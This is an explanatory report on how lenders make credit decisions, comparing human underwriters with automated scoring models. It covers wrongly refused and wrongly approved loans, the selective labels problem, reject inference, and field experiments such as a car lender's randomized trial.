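# Human review and automated decisions in lending: wrongly refused and wrongly approved credit

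## How a credit decision is made and the two ways it can be wrong

In a credit decision, a lender chooses whether to grant a loan and usually also sets its size, price and length. For most of the history of banking, an employee made that decision after reading the application and often meeting the applicant. Lenders later adopted credit scoring, which uses a statistical model to turn recorded facts about an applicant into a number representing the chance of repayment. Today a lender can use the model alone, leave the decision to staff, or combine the two.

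Any method of making credit decisions will refuse some people who would have repaid and approve some who will not. Much of the argument over automated lending is about which method makes fewer of these errors. Critics of automation worry that computers will refuse creditworthy borrowers without anyone hearing their case, while critics of human discretion worry that salespeople will push through loans that borrowers cannot afford.

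In this report, sales staff are the people who bring in applications, such as car dealers and branch sellers, and who may influence price or approval. An underwriter is the employee who decides whether to grant credit and on what terms. Studies of banks often call this person a "loan officer". The cutoff is the score, or the predicted probability of default, at which a lender switches from approving to refusing.

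### A car loan arranged by a dealer

In about 90% of US car loans, the dealer approaches the lender for the buyer, according to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025). The study examines automated underwriting and draws partly on lenders' own prospectuses.

A car buyer first agrees on a vehicle and price with a salesperson, then goes to the dealership's finance desk. An employee there records the buyer's address, income, housing costs and Social Security number, adds the details of the car and the proposed loan terms, and sends the application electronically, often to several lenders at once.

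Each lender pulls a credit report, generally from one of the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). If the applicant has enough credit history, the report includes a FICO score, the standard American summary of a person's repayment record. Lenders also use custom scores that outside scoring companies develop for them. The lender uses the scores and the structure of the deal to place the applicant in a risk tier, which determines the price of the loan.

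Software then checks the application against the lender's policy rules, which limit things such as the loan relative to the car's value, the monthly payment relative to income, and the car's age and mileage. Many combinations of scores and limits can lead to automatic approval, which typically goes to applicants with a clean record, stable finances and a favourable deal. Applicants with a damaged record, heavy debts, a low score or a loan that is large for the car tend to get an automatic refusal.

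The rest go to an underwriter, whom car lenders call a credit analyst. According to Khoei, an application is referred either because its terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval or because its data are incomplete or inconsistent, as when a Social Security number does not match an address. In the second case, the analyst may ring the dealer to resolve the problem. The analyst does not see everything that went into the software's recommendation and relies on the lender's guidelines and professional judgement. The analyst may approve the application, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as a co-applicant, a larger down payment or a cheaper car. The decision goes back to the dealer, who tells the customer.

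In the usual American arrangement, the buyer then signs an instalment contract with the dealership, which sells it to the lender. The firm that carries the risk of default may therefore never have spoken to the borrower. Before any model runs, the sales staff have helped choose the lenders, typed in the income and proposed the terms, so even a lender that automates every decision is judging a file that a salesperson put together.

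### A loan from a bank branch

Banks follow many of the same steps when making small-business loans, but with fewer firms involved and more conversation. In 2022, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, asked banks how they make these loans. Its *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) reports the results, which exclude credit cards.

At 89% of small banks, someone with a say in the decision meets the business owner applying for credit at some stage. The same is true at 39% of large banks, and at fewer than a quarter of banks with over $50 billion in assets. Banks look at financial statements, personal credit scores, collateral and guarantees, and at many banks a loan officer also writes an assessment.

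How many people must then approve the loan depends mainly on its size. At 89% of small banks and 85% of large ones, the first decision-maker can approve a $25,000 loan alone. For a $1 million loan, those shares fall to 12% and 32%. At 62% of small banks, a board member or the whole board takes part if the loan is large and complex enough. An existing relationship with the customer rarely reduces the number of approvals needed, but a good record on an earlier loan speeds up the process at nearly three-quarters of banks.

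The seller and the underwriter may therefore be close colleagues in a branch, or the same person. When the seller is a dealer, the two work for different companies and communicate mostly through a form.

### Hard and soft information

A model can use only information that someone has recorded. In *Information*, a survey of the research, Liberti and Petersen (2019) define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and pass on impersonally, and with content that does not depend on who collected it. Income and repayment history are examples. Soft information is difficult to standardize and loses value outside the setting where it was gathered. Examples include the explanation for a missed payment and a loan officer's impression of how well an owner understands the business.

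The boundary between hard and soft information can shift. As the FDIC points out, an officer who reads a business plan and scores it out of ten has turned soft information into hard information. Conversely, the figures in a set of accounts may mean little to a reader who does not know the industry.

The type of information also affects how a lender organises its work. A bank that relies on credit scores can have one employee collect them and another employee, or a computer, decide, but a bank that relies on soft information generally has to give both tasks to one person or a small group. The survey supports this for small loans. For most or all loans of $25,000, 81% of small banks consider a loan officer's assessment, compared with 44% of large banks. When asked what matters most in an application of that size, 59% of large banks chose credit-bureau information, compared with 11% of small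 banks. Most small banks chose the business's financial position, which is also hard information, so they mostly use soft information to supplement the numbers.

None of this settles whether soft information improves decisions. It may help a lender recognize that a risky-looking applicant is safe, or it may lead the lender to approve a persuasive applicant who should be refused.

### Where people come in, and how much lenders automate

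In a fully automated decision, the lender issues an approval or refusal without a person examining the application. In human-in-the-loop review, a person sees the model's output and can change the decision before it takes effect. A change of that kind is an override: an approving override grants what the model would refuse, and a refusing override does the opposite. There are also lenders at which an underwriter makes the decision and treats the score as one fact among several. (Legal definitions of an automated decision draw the lines differently.)

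Real systems mix these forms. The car lenders that Khoei describes automate clear approvals and clear refusals and send the remaining applications to analysts. The analysts see only part of the software's reasoning and judge each application afresh, so this is closer to a division of labour than to a check on the model. The US Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, uses a scorecard that never refuses an application automatically. It returns either "Accept" or "Refer", and a human underwriter must review any application that is referred.

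The phrase "human in the loop" can also describe very little human involvement. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 of the banks it supervises, 10 of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which collects the banks' own accounts, the banks interpreted the phrase in different ways, and for some it meant only explaining the decision to a customer who asked. By then the decision has taken effect, and someone who can explain the decision but not reverse it has no influence on either kind of error.

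The available surveys give a rough picture of how far lenders have automated credit decisions by 2026. They mostly record whether firms use a technology, and do not count the share of decisions that no person examined.

- In the euro area, the ECB's banks said that AI supports human decisions on credit, with small retail loans as the exception. The ECB writes on one slide that banks "sometimes" automate those and on another that they "often" do. No bank in the sample used generative AI for credit scoring.
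- In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes.
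- In the United States, the FDIC found that 46% of large banks and 9% of small ones used a credit-scoring model to automate some small-business lending. Some 28% of large banks would approve a $25,000 loan automatically, 11% a $250,000 loan and 1% a $1 million loan. These answers date from 2022.
- Worldwide, 54% of financial firms reported using AI in credit risk and underwriting, mostly in pilots or development, in CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by a University of Cambridge research centre that ended in January 2026.

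The British figures concern AI agents, so they do not show how much lending is automated. A bank that gives agents no part in approvals may still let a conventional scorecard approve most of its credit-card applications. An earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered AI more broadly and found that 55% of AI uses across the industry involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. Those uses range from fraud alerts to trading, so the survey does not isolate lending either.

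The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey 2022* (2022) defines automated underwriting in its questionnaire as underwriting and decisions without human intervention. It reports that about one US bank in ten had a scoring system that could automate at least part of the work, but fewer than one in thirty used one to approve loans outright. Some of the other banks with such systems presumably let the model refuse applicants but not approve them, so an employee checks every approval but not every refusal.

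Car lending is more automated, but the extent varies by lender. Khoei used the loan-by-loan reports that US issuers of publicly traded car-loan securities must file, which record whether a person or a system underwrote each loan. Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on automation. Nissan's finance arm underwrote more than half its loans by hand, and Fifth Third Bank did so for all of them. The automated share barely changed between 2018 and 2022. The probability of automated underwriting jumped at particular FICO scores instead of changing smoothly. At Nissan it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720, and at Volkswagen's finance arm it rose by 20 points at 660 and 24 at 700. The reports cover only loans that lenders made, so they don't show whether a person or a system refused the other applications.

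*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. FT Longitude conducted the survey with its sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI software to banks and so have an interest in the result. The forecast implies that most banks do not think they make decisions this way at scale yet.

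### False denials and false approvals

A lender makes a false denial when it refuses an applicant who would have repaid on the terms requested, and a false approval when it approves an applicant who then defaults.

Both definitions leave some cases unclear. Whether an approval counts as false depends on how long the loan is followed. In Khoei's main sample of new-car loans, 1.2% had defaulted after 12 months, 2.9% after 24 and 4.7% after 36. A conditional approval can have the same effect as a false denial if the buyer would have repaid the original loan but cannot afford the larger down payment the analyst demands. And since dealers send applications to several lenders, a false denial by one may not harm the buyer if another approves the loan on similar terms.

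The research literature has no settled names for the two errors, and authors use the statistical labels in opposite ways. A false denial is a Type I error if the hypothesis being tested is "this applicant will repay", but a Type II error if it is "this applicant will default". "False positive" is just as ambiguous. It means a false denial if the model is meant to detect defaulters, and a false approval if the model is meant to find creditworthy people. A claim that a model halves false positives could therefore refer to either error, and the reader can tell which only by checking what the author counted as positive.

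### The break-even default probability

The two errors do not cost a lender the same amount. Let G be the profit on a loan that the borrower repays and L the loss on a loan that defaults. If an applicant's probability of default is p, the expected profit from approving is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Setting this to zero gives G = p × (G + L), and so

break-even p = G / (G + L).

A lender that cares only about expected profit approves applicants whose probability of default is below the break-even point and refuses those above it. If the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on one that defaults, the break-even probability is 1,000 / 6,000, or 16.7%. One default wipes out the profit on five repaid loans, so the lender gains by refusing a group of applicants if fewer than five would have repaid for each one who would have defaulted.

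The break-even probability of default changes with G and L. If good collateral cuts the loss to $2,000, break-even rises to 33.3%, and some people whom the lender used to refuse become worth lending to, although nothing about them has changed. A higher interest rate raises G, but it may also raise p by making the loan harder to repay. The formula ignores the timing of a default, although one in the third month usually costs the lender more than one in the fiftieth. It also ignores limits on funds, which may lead a lender to refuse applicants whose default risk is well below break-even. Neither G nor L includes costs to the applicant, such as losing a job for lack of a car.

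A refusal can be reasonable when it is made and still prove wrong. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 30% chance of default, given everything the lender knows. That is above the break-even point, and approving them all would lose $80,000 on average, so refusing them is reasonable. Yet about 70 of them would have repaid, which makes those refusals false denials. No underwriter could have avoided these without more information. Refusing an applicant with a 10% chance of default is unreasonable, because the loan has an expected profit of $400. That refusal is a mistake by the lender's own standard even if the applicant would have defaulted.

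Some cases fall between these because the lender could have known more. Khoei mentions borrowers whose finances have recovered since a bankruptcy but whose scores remain low because the bankruptcy is still on their credit report, where it typically stays for seven to ten years. A model that uses only the score may put such a person's chance of default at 30%, while an analyst who looks at the whole file may put it at 8%. The automatic refusal was reasonable given the score alone. Whether the lender should have looked further depends on how much a closer look costs and how often it would improve the decision, and much of the argument about human review is about these two questions.

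### One thousand applicants and two cutoffs

Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 850 would repay and 150 would default, with G and L still at $1,000 and $5,000. One model scores everybody, and the lender can set a strict or a looser cutoff.

| | Strict cutoff | Looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repay | 640 | 715 |
| Approved, default (false approvals) | 60 | 85 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false denials) | 210 | 135 |
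| Refused, would have defaulted | 90 | 65 |
| Profit | $340,000 | $290,000 |

The looser cutoff spares 75 people a false denial and costs the lender $50,000. It approves 100 more applicants, of whom 75 repay and 25 default. Their 25% default rate is above the break-even rate of 16.7%, so the lender loses money on them as a group. A manager who looked only at the average would miss this, because the default rate across all 800 approved loans is 10.6%, well below break-even.

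Which cutoff earns more depends on the cost of a default. If a default cost $3,000 instead of $5,000, break-even would be exactly 25% and both cutoffs would earn $460,000. At $2,000, the looser cutoff would earn $545,000 and the strict one $520,000. Under the strict cutoff, 70% of the people refused would have repaid. That share mostly reflects how many applicants are good and how much a default costs, more than any flaw in the model.

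Better judgement, by a human or a machine, reduces both errors, whereas moving the cutoff reduces one but increases the other. If a better judge also approves 700 people, but 660 of them repay and 40 default, false denials fall from 210 to 190, false approvals fall from 60 to 40, and profit rises to $460,000.

Yet this better judge still makes more false denials than the weaker model does at the looser cutoff, 190 against 135. A bank that replaced its underwriters with a less accurate but more lenient model would refuse fewer good borrowers, and someone who counted only false denials would credit the technology for the effect of a looser policy. Similarly, an accurate model with a strict cutoff can look bad because it refuses many good borrowers. A fair comparison of people and models has to hold the approval rate fixed or assign a cost to both errors. It also has to find out whether the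 refused applicants would have repaid. The table assumes those outcomes, but a lender can't observe them because it sees repayment only on the loans it makes.

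## Why false denials are hard to count

*Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper about estimating risk from incomplete records, reports that the US online lender LendingClub made 53,367 loans with a known outcome in 2012 and refused another 337,277 applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%, which is an exact count of the false approvals. The false denials can't be counted because LendingClub's records don't show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. If they would also have defaulted at a rate of 16%, about 283,000 of the refusals were false denials. If 60% of them would have defaulted, the number falls to about 135,000.

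### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's own decisions select which applicants have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A lender can also miss the outcome for someone it approves. In the model of competing banks in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025), a bank learns nothing about an applicant who takes a cheaper offer elsewhere.

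A false denial looks like any other refused application, whereas a false approval leaves a record of missed payments and, at many lenders, of the employee who signed off the loan. Staff whose pay depends on how loans perform have a reason to be strict, because the lender can penalise them for defaults but cannot tell when they have turned away a good borrower.

### How a model can repeat past refusals

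A credit model is trained on loans whose outcomes are known, which means loans that earlier staff or an earlier model approved. Suppose a lender's underwriters refused nearly every seasonal worker for ten years. The lender's records would contain almost no repaid loans showing that many seasonal workers are safe borrowers, so a model trained on those records would have to extrapolate from other borrowers with irregular incomes. If that model also refuses seasonal workers, the next one will have no better evidence.

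A model can also approve too many people. If underwriters approved a few seasonal workers who had large savings, but nobody recorded the savings, the data will show that seasonal workers almost always repaid. A model trained on that data will underestimate the risk of lending to seasonal workers without savings. Banasik and Crook explain in *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* that a model can learn to recognise defaulters only because lenders accidentally approve some.

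Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that repeatedly approved applicants, observed repayment and retrained its model. The model came to underestimate the risk of new applicants. The applicants it ranked safest had a default rate of 1.4% when it was tested on past approvals, but 21% when it was tested on a representative sample of applicants. Only about 30% of the simulated applicants were good risks, so the gap would probably be smaller at most lenders. Still, any lender that tests a model on its own approved loans risks underestimating defaults in the same way.

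Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation*, studied a model that learned from human decisions. Employees of an Asian micro-lender had approved 44% of 311,200 applications over 33 months. The people they approved had higher incomes and more education than those they refused, and 22% of those approved owned a home, compared with 13% of those refused. The researchers then persuaded the lender to approve everyone for three weeks, which produced 5,999 loans for testing models.

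They measured each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained only on approved loans scored 0.66. A version that also used the refused applications, whose outcomes were unknown, scored 0.71 and earned about 9% more profit. It also approved people with slightly lower incomes. The first model had therefore picked up some of the employees' preference for better-off applicants, and that preference cost the lender money.

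A lender that does not make such loans may treat a model's agreement with its past refusals as evidence that they were correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia, built on approved loans. When its developers applied it to 264 refused applicants, it rated 256 as high risk, 8 as medium risk and none as low risk. They concluded that the refusals rested on "genuine credit risk indicators". They may be right, but the result shows only that the scorecard agrees with the earlier decisions, because it had no information about how any refused applicant would have repaid.

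Routine monitoring may not reveal a problem either. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy fell only slightly in models trained on applicants who had passed earlier selection.

### What reject inference assumes

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes with reject inference, which means estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to build or test a model. Kozodoi and colleagues describe several versions, each based on an assumption about those outcomes.

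- The crudest version labels every refused applicant as a defaulter, which amounts to assuming that the lender has never made a false denial.
- Another uses a model built on approved loans to score the refused applicants, then labels those below some score as defaulters. Any error in the model passes into the new labels.
- Parcelling sorts refused applicants into score bands and assigns each band a default rate, usually higher than the rate among approved applicants with similar scores. It works if the lender guesses correctly how much higher the rate should be.
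- Reweighting gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones. It cannot help with kinds of applicants whom the lender never approved.

Some methods work only if outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that approved applicants are no more likely to repay than refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics. This holds if the lender has always followed a documented score, but fails if staff depart from the score because of something they know that is not in the file. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an employee who refuses a high-scoring applicant because of a County Court Judgment (a British court order to pay a debt) that the model does not take into account.

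Suppose two applicants have identical files and an analyst approves the one who explains a missed payment more convincingly. Using the approved applicant's repayment record to predict how the other would have repaid is reasonable if the analyst was guessing, but too optimistic if the analyst is a good judge. Good human judgement based on soft information therefore makes it harder to estimate from the lender's records how many good borrowers it refused.

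Statisticians can sometimes correct for this with a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains why lenders rarely have one. A lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps, and that characteristic then influences approval. He re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger dataset and found no usable shadow variable in either.

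Specialists disagree about whether reject inference is worth the effort. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some attribute any benefit to chance while others expect moderate gains. To limit guesswork, a recent method in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) infers outcomes only where the refused applicant is not an outlier and the prediction is confident. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, their own method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by training the model only on approved applicants. They concluded that lenders have more to gain from correcting how they test models than how they train them.

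### Why a lower default rate does not show better decisions

A lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that it judges borrowers better. Suppose lenders A and B each receive 1,000 similar applications. A refuses 30%, and 8% of its loans default. B refuses 20%, and 9% of its loans default. A may have the lower default rate only because it refused 100 more applicants.

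| | Lender A | Lender B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 800 | 100 |
| Defaulted | 56 | 72 | 16 |
| Repaid | 644 | 728 | 84 |

If everyone A approves would also get a loan from B, then B's approvals consist of A's 700 plus 100 more. Those 100 people account for the 16 extra defaults, so their default rate is

(800 × 9% − 700 × 8%) / (800 − 700) = 16%.

Lender B approves 100 applicants whom lender A refuses. Of these, 16 would default and 84 would repay, so A's refusals of the 84 are false denials. With a profit of $1,000 on each repaid loan and a loss of $5,000 on each default, a 16% default rate is just below break-even. B therefore gains $4,000 from the extra loans and finishes with a profit of $368,000 to A's $364,000, despite its higher default rate. The default rates alone cannot show which lender has the better policy.

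The 16% depends on A's approvals being a subset of B's. Suppose instead that only 600 people would get a loan from both. A then approves 100 people whom B refuses, and B approves 200 whom A refuses. B still has 16 more defaults, but that number is now the difference between the defaults in these two groups. Both of the following cases fit the totals. If 5 of A's 100 default, then 21 of B's 200 do, a rate of 10.5%, and A would profit by lending to those 200. If 30 of A's 100 default, then 46 of B's 200 do, a rate of 23%, and A would lose money by lending to them.

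If the two sets of applicants are alike, they contain equal numbers of people who would repay. A lends to 644 of these people and B to 728, so A still makes 84 more false denials than B overall, even if the two lenders approve different people. But the totals no longer show whether the people A refuses and B approves are worth lending to.

Both conclusions also require that the applicants really are similar and that the lenders offer similar terms and follow the loans for the same length of time. The samples must also be large. Chance alone gives the 16% estimate a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 1,000 applications each, falling to about one point with 100,000 each.

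In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael used one online lender's records to estimate that applicants would have been 70% more likely to be refused by a traditional model than by the lender's own. The people who benefited most from the lender's model had low scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted. The lender knows how they repaid because it approved them, but its records cannot show whether applicants refused by both models would have repaid.

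### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

Researchers have found several ways round the selective labels problem. Each reveals something about a particular group of applicants.

| Design | What it identifies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a random sample below the cutoff | Repayment among the kinds of applicants sampled | The lender makes every loan in the sample |
| Credit-bureau records | Repayment by refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere | Those borrowers and their loans are comparable |
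| Comparison around a cutoff | Outcomes for applicants near the cutoff | Nothing else changes at the cutoff |
| Random assignment to strict or lenient officers | Repayment by applicants whom only lenient officers approve | Lenient officers approve everyone whom strict ones would |
| Random assignment to human or model | The difference in errors between the two methods | Loan terms are the same under both |

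The first design is the most direct. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, a lender that randomly approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain, including some it would normally have refused. About 66% of these borrowers went at least three months without paying, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. Monedo's usual selection was therefore much better than chance, although about a third of the people approved at random did not go that long without paying.

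These figures cannot be used to work out the default rate among the people Monedo refused. Monedo approved 69% of its ordinary applications, so even if everyone it refused would have defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%, which is lower than the rate in the random sample. The random sample must therefore have contained a riskier mix of applicants, perhaps because it came from another period.

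Random approvals cost money, but a lender does not need many. The strict lender in the earlier table of two cutoffs refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants, and 70% of those refused would have repaid. Out of 100,000 applicants, it could approve a random 2% of the 30,000 it would normally refuse. It would lose about $480,000 on those 600 loans, or 1.4% of its profit, and could then estimate the share of good borrowers among its refusals to within about four percentage points.

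Experiments on existing datasets also suggest that small samples are enough. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2–5% of refused applicants could show how badly past refusals had distorted a model, at almost no cost, although approving none of them scored best on standard accuracy measures. At the Asian micro-lender, Hu and colleagues found that adding outcomes for a random 1% of the test applications, about 60 loans, raised their model's score from 0.706 to 0.721. That is a large gain from so few loans, but it comes from one lender. A cautious lender can also limit how far below the cutoff it approves applicants and how often, as *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes, but it then learns nothing about applicants below that limit.

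### A second look at refused applicants in South Africa

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) tested what happened when a lender reconsidered some of its refusals. The lender made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. A scoring model screened out the worst applicants and recommended a decision on the others, but branch staff had the final say. Senior managers suspected that staff were too strict, and branch managers' pay depended partly on loan performance.

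For two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches divided the applicants they refused into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. Software then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve, giving those with better scores a higher chance. The officers still refused nearly half and lent to 172.

By May 2005, 71.5% of these 172 borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 whom the officers had originally approved. About 123 of the refusals were therefore false denials, so the managers' suspicion was right, at least for these applicants. After staff costs, the lender earned an average of about $32 on each reconsidered loan and $45 on each ordinary one.

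The officers presumably approved those of the 325 who looked safest, so the 71.5% is likely to be too high for marginal applicants in general. The random selection still allows a range. If everyone the officers refused again would have defaulted, 38% of the 325 refusals were false denials. If all of them would have repaid, the figure is 85%. The experiment provides no evidence about the 705 applicants whom the officers considered hopeless.

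The results also differed by credit score. Among applicants with high scores, 68% of the reconsidered borrowers repaid in full, compared with 78% of those approved normally, so the borrowers originally refused were weaker as a group. Among applicants with low scores, the reconsidered borrowers did slightly better, at 75% against 69%. That difference could easily be chance, because the group had only 85 reconsidered loans, but there is no sign that the lender was good at telling which low-scoring applicants would repay.

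### Borrowing elsewhere, cutoffs and the choice of officer

A lender can check credit-bureau records, without making extra loans, to see whether applicants it refused repaid someone else. These records show outcomes only for people whom another lender approved, often for a different amount or at a different price. Some refused applicants never find another loan. Karlan and Zinman found that applicants who did not get a second look did not make up the difference by borrowing elsewhere.

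A refusal may also make the applicant more likely to default later. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) studied a rule under which the timing of a credit inquiry determines whether it counts against a person's score. An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average, and among people with earlier black marks on their records, it raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years. Someone who is refused and keeps applying may collect more inquiries and so become more likely to default. A later default on another loan therefore does not prove that the refusal was correct.

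Someone who scores 659 is usually much like someone who scores 660, so researchers can compare people just above and just below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 660 and borrowers just above it default at 12%, applicants just below it would probably default at a similar rate. A lender that breaks even at a 16.7% default rate would then be refusing people it could profitably approve. Researchers can also compare the later finances of people on either side to learn how getting a loan affects them, as a study of a Peruvian bank did. Neither comparison reveals much about applicants far below the cutoff, and both are unreliable if something else, such as the interest rate, also changes at the cutoff.

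Some lenders assign applications to officers at random, as the Asian micro-lender did. Strict and lenient officers then receive similar applicants, so the calculation for lenders A and B applies to them directly. If lenient officers approve 80% and strict ones 70%, the extra defaults divided by the extra approvals give the default rate of applicants whose approval depends on which officer they get. This also relies on the subset assumption, which fails if a generally strict officer approves some applicants, such as restaurant owners, whom lenient colleagues would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers one method that aims for an exact answer and another that gives a range. In tests, the range method tended to be more stable.

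A lender can compare people with models by randomly assigning each application to one or the other, as a car-loan experiment did. The lender still sees repayment only on approved loans. But because both methods receive the same mix of applicants, the one that produces more repaid loans per 1,000 applications has made fewer false denials, and the one that produces fewer defaulted loans has made fewer false approvals. The comparison requires the number of applications as well as the default rate on approved loans. It also requires similar loan terms, because an underwriter who cuts the loan amount may prevent a default that would have happened with the model's larger loan.

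## The case for letting the model decide

An underwriter can keep only some of an application's details in mind, works less carefully when busy, and at many lenders earns more from an approval than from a refusal. A model applies the same weights to every application, regardless of workload or commission. If these differences matter, a lender that replaced its underwriters with a good model would reduce both false denials and false approvals, which it can't do by moving the approval cutoff.

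Supporters of automation can accept that models make errors and still argue that those errors are easier to find and correct than an underwriter's. A lender can run a model on last year's applications with a different cutoff and see which decisions change. It can't repeat an underwriter's review in the same way, because the underwriter would remember the first one.

### What inconsistency costs

Suppose an underwriter estimates default risk correctly on average, but each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lender's break-even default probability is 16.7%, as in the earlier examples. Applicants with a true risk of 12% are worth approving, but the underwriter will refuse about 17% of them. Applicants with a true risk of 22% are not worth approving, but the underwriter will approve about 14% of them.

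With 100 applicants in each group, the underwriter refuses 17 of the safer applicants, about 15 of whom would have repaid. Each of these refusals costs the lender $280 in expected profit, and each approval in the riskier group costs it $320. These losses total about $9,500 for the 200 applicants, and a model that always gave the correct figure would prevent all of them.

A consistent model can repeat the same mistake for every similar applicant. If it estimates the safer group's risk of default at 18% instead of 12%, it refuses all 100 of them, including the 88 who would have repaid. The erratic underwriter would have approved most of these people. Consistency therefore helps only if the model's estimates are reasonably accurate for the type of applicant being assessed.

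Some evidence suggests that workload affects human decisions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, studied retail loan officers at a major Chinese bank. When the officers were short of attention, they were more likely to refuse applicants of low socioeconomic status without a careful review. Some of those refusals were presumably false denials that a less hurried officer would have avoided. *Making sense of soft information* (2018), a study of a credit union's internal reports, found that officers' use of soft information led to worse loans when the officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. Neither finding shows that a model would have done better, because that would require a direct comparison.

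### A car lender's experiment

The best direct comparison comes from a large US lender that finances cars for people with poor credit. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analyses an experiment the lender ran in its ordinary business. From 2013, the lender randomly sent each application to an underwriter or an automated system, with equal probability. The system did the underwriter's whole job, including deciding whether to approve the loan and setting its price. Dealers and borrowers did not know about the experiment.

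Jansen and colleagues report that about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states led to roughly 140,000 loans. The average loan was about $17,800 over 69 months. They calculated profit by subtracting what the lender paid for the loan from the present value of everything it collected, and expressed the result as a percentage of the amount paid.

| | Underwriters' loans | Model's loans |
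|---|---|---|
| Profit | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Default rate | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| Average interest rate | 18.7% | 19.1% |

The model's loans were 10.2% more profitable and defaulted 6.8% less often, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher. The lender also paid dealers about half a day sooner on these loans.

When the records stopped in July 2019, only about 19,000 loans had reached the end of their original term, so the researchers had to project some payments on the rest. The result does not seem to depend on these projections, since among the 19,000 loans the model's profit was 2.5 points higher and its default rate 1.7 points lower. But the records do not cover the economic shock of 2020.

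*Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the paper, reported no difference in defaults after 12 or 18 months, but after 36 months the model's loans had defaulted 8.3% less often. A lender that ran such a trial for only a year would have concluded that the model was no better at avoiding defaults.

Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. On an average loan, the higher rate adds about $4.50 to the monthly payment, or about $300 over the full term, compared with a total profit gap of roughly $480 per loan. Many loans end early, through default or prepayment, so the higher rate probably explains less of the gap than these figures suggest. Still, a borrower whom the lender would have approved either way paid slightly more under automation.

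The model was simple. The online appendix by Jansen and colleagues describes it as an equation whose weights came from a regression. The underwriters set prices by risk tier, so someone who only just qualified for the best tier paid no more than its safest member. The equation could set a different price for each borrower.

Part of the gain may therefore have come from replacing a crude pricing table, and underwriters who could see the equation's result might have achieved some of the same gain. The experiment can't show whether they would have, because it had no group of underwriters working with the model.

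In the appendix, the researchers also test the argument from consistency. They predicted each loan's interest rate from the recorded facts about the borrower, car and loan, and measured how far the actual rate was from the prediction. The model's rates were closer, but only by about 0.06 standard deviations on average. The underwriters were not pricing at random, and a difference this small is unlikely to explain much of the profit gap.

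### Complex loans and the 125% limit

In this experiment, the model had its largest advantage with borrowers who had low credit scores and high debt payments relative to income. These are the kind of difficult cases in which defenders of human review often say people are most useful. The next table divides borrowers into thirds on each measure and shows, in percentage points, how much more profit the model's loans earned.

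| | High debt-to-income | Medium | Low debt-to-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Jansen and colleagues write in their abstract that people and the model performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, but the table suggests the model still had an advantage on them, though a smaller one. Even among borrowers with high scores and low debts, the model's loans earned 2.6 points more.

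The researchers also measured complexity separately from risk. Using over 15 years of earlier loans, they called a loan complex if predictions for similar loans had tended to be far off. The model's profit advantage grew with complexity even after they allowed for the likelihood of default. However, they built the complexity measure from recorded facts, so it cannot identify applicants whose files leave out something important. Those are the applicants an underwriter with soft information might be able to help.

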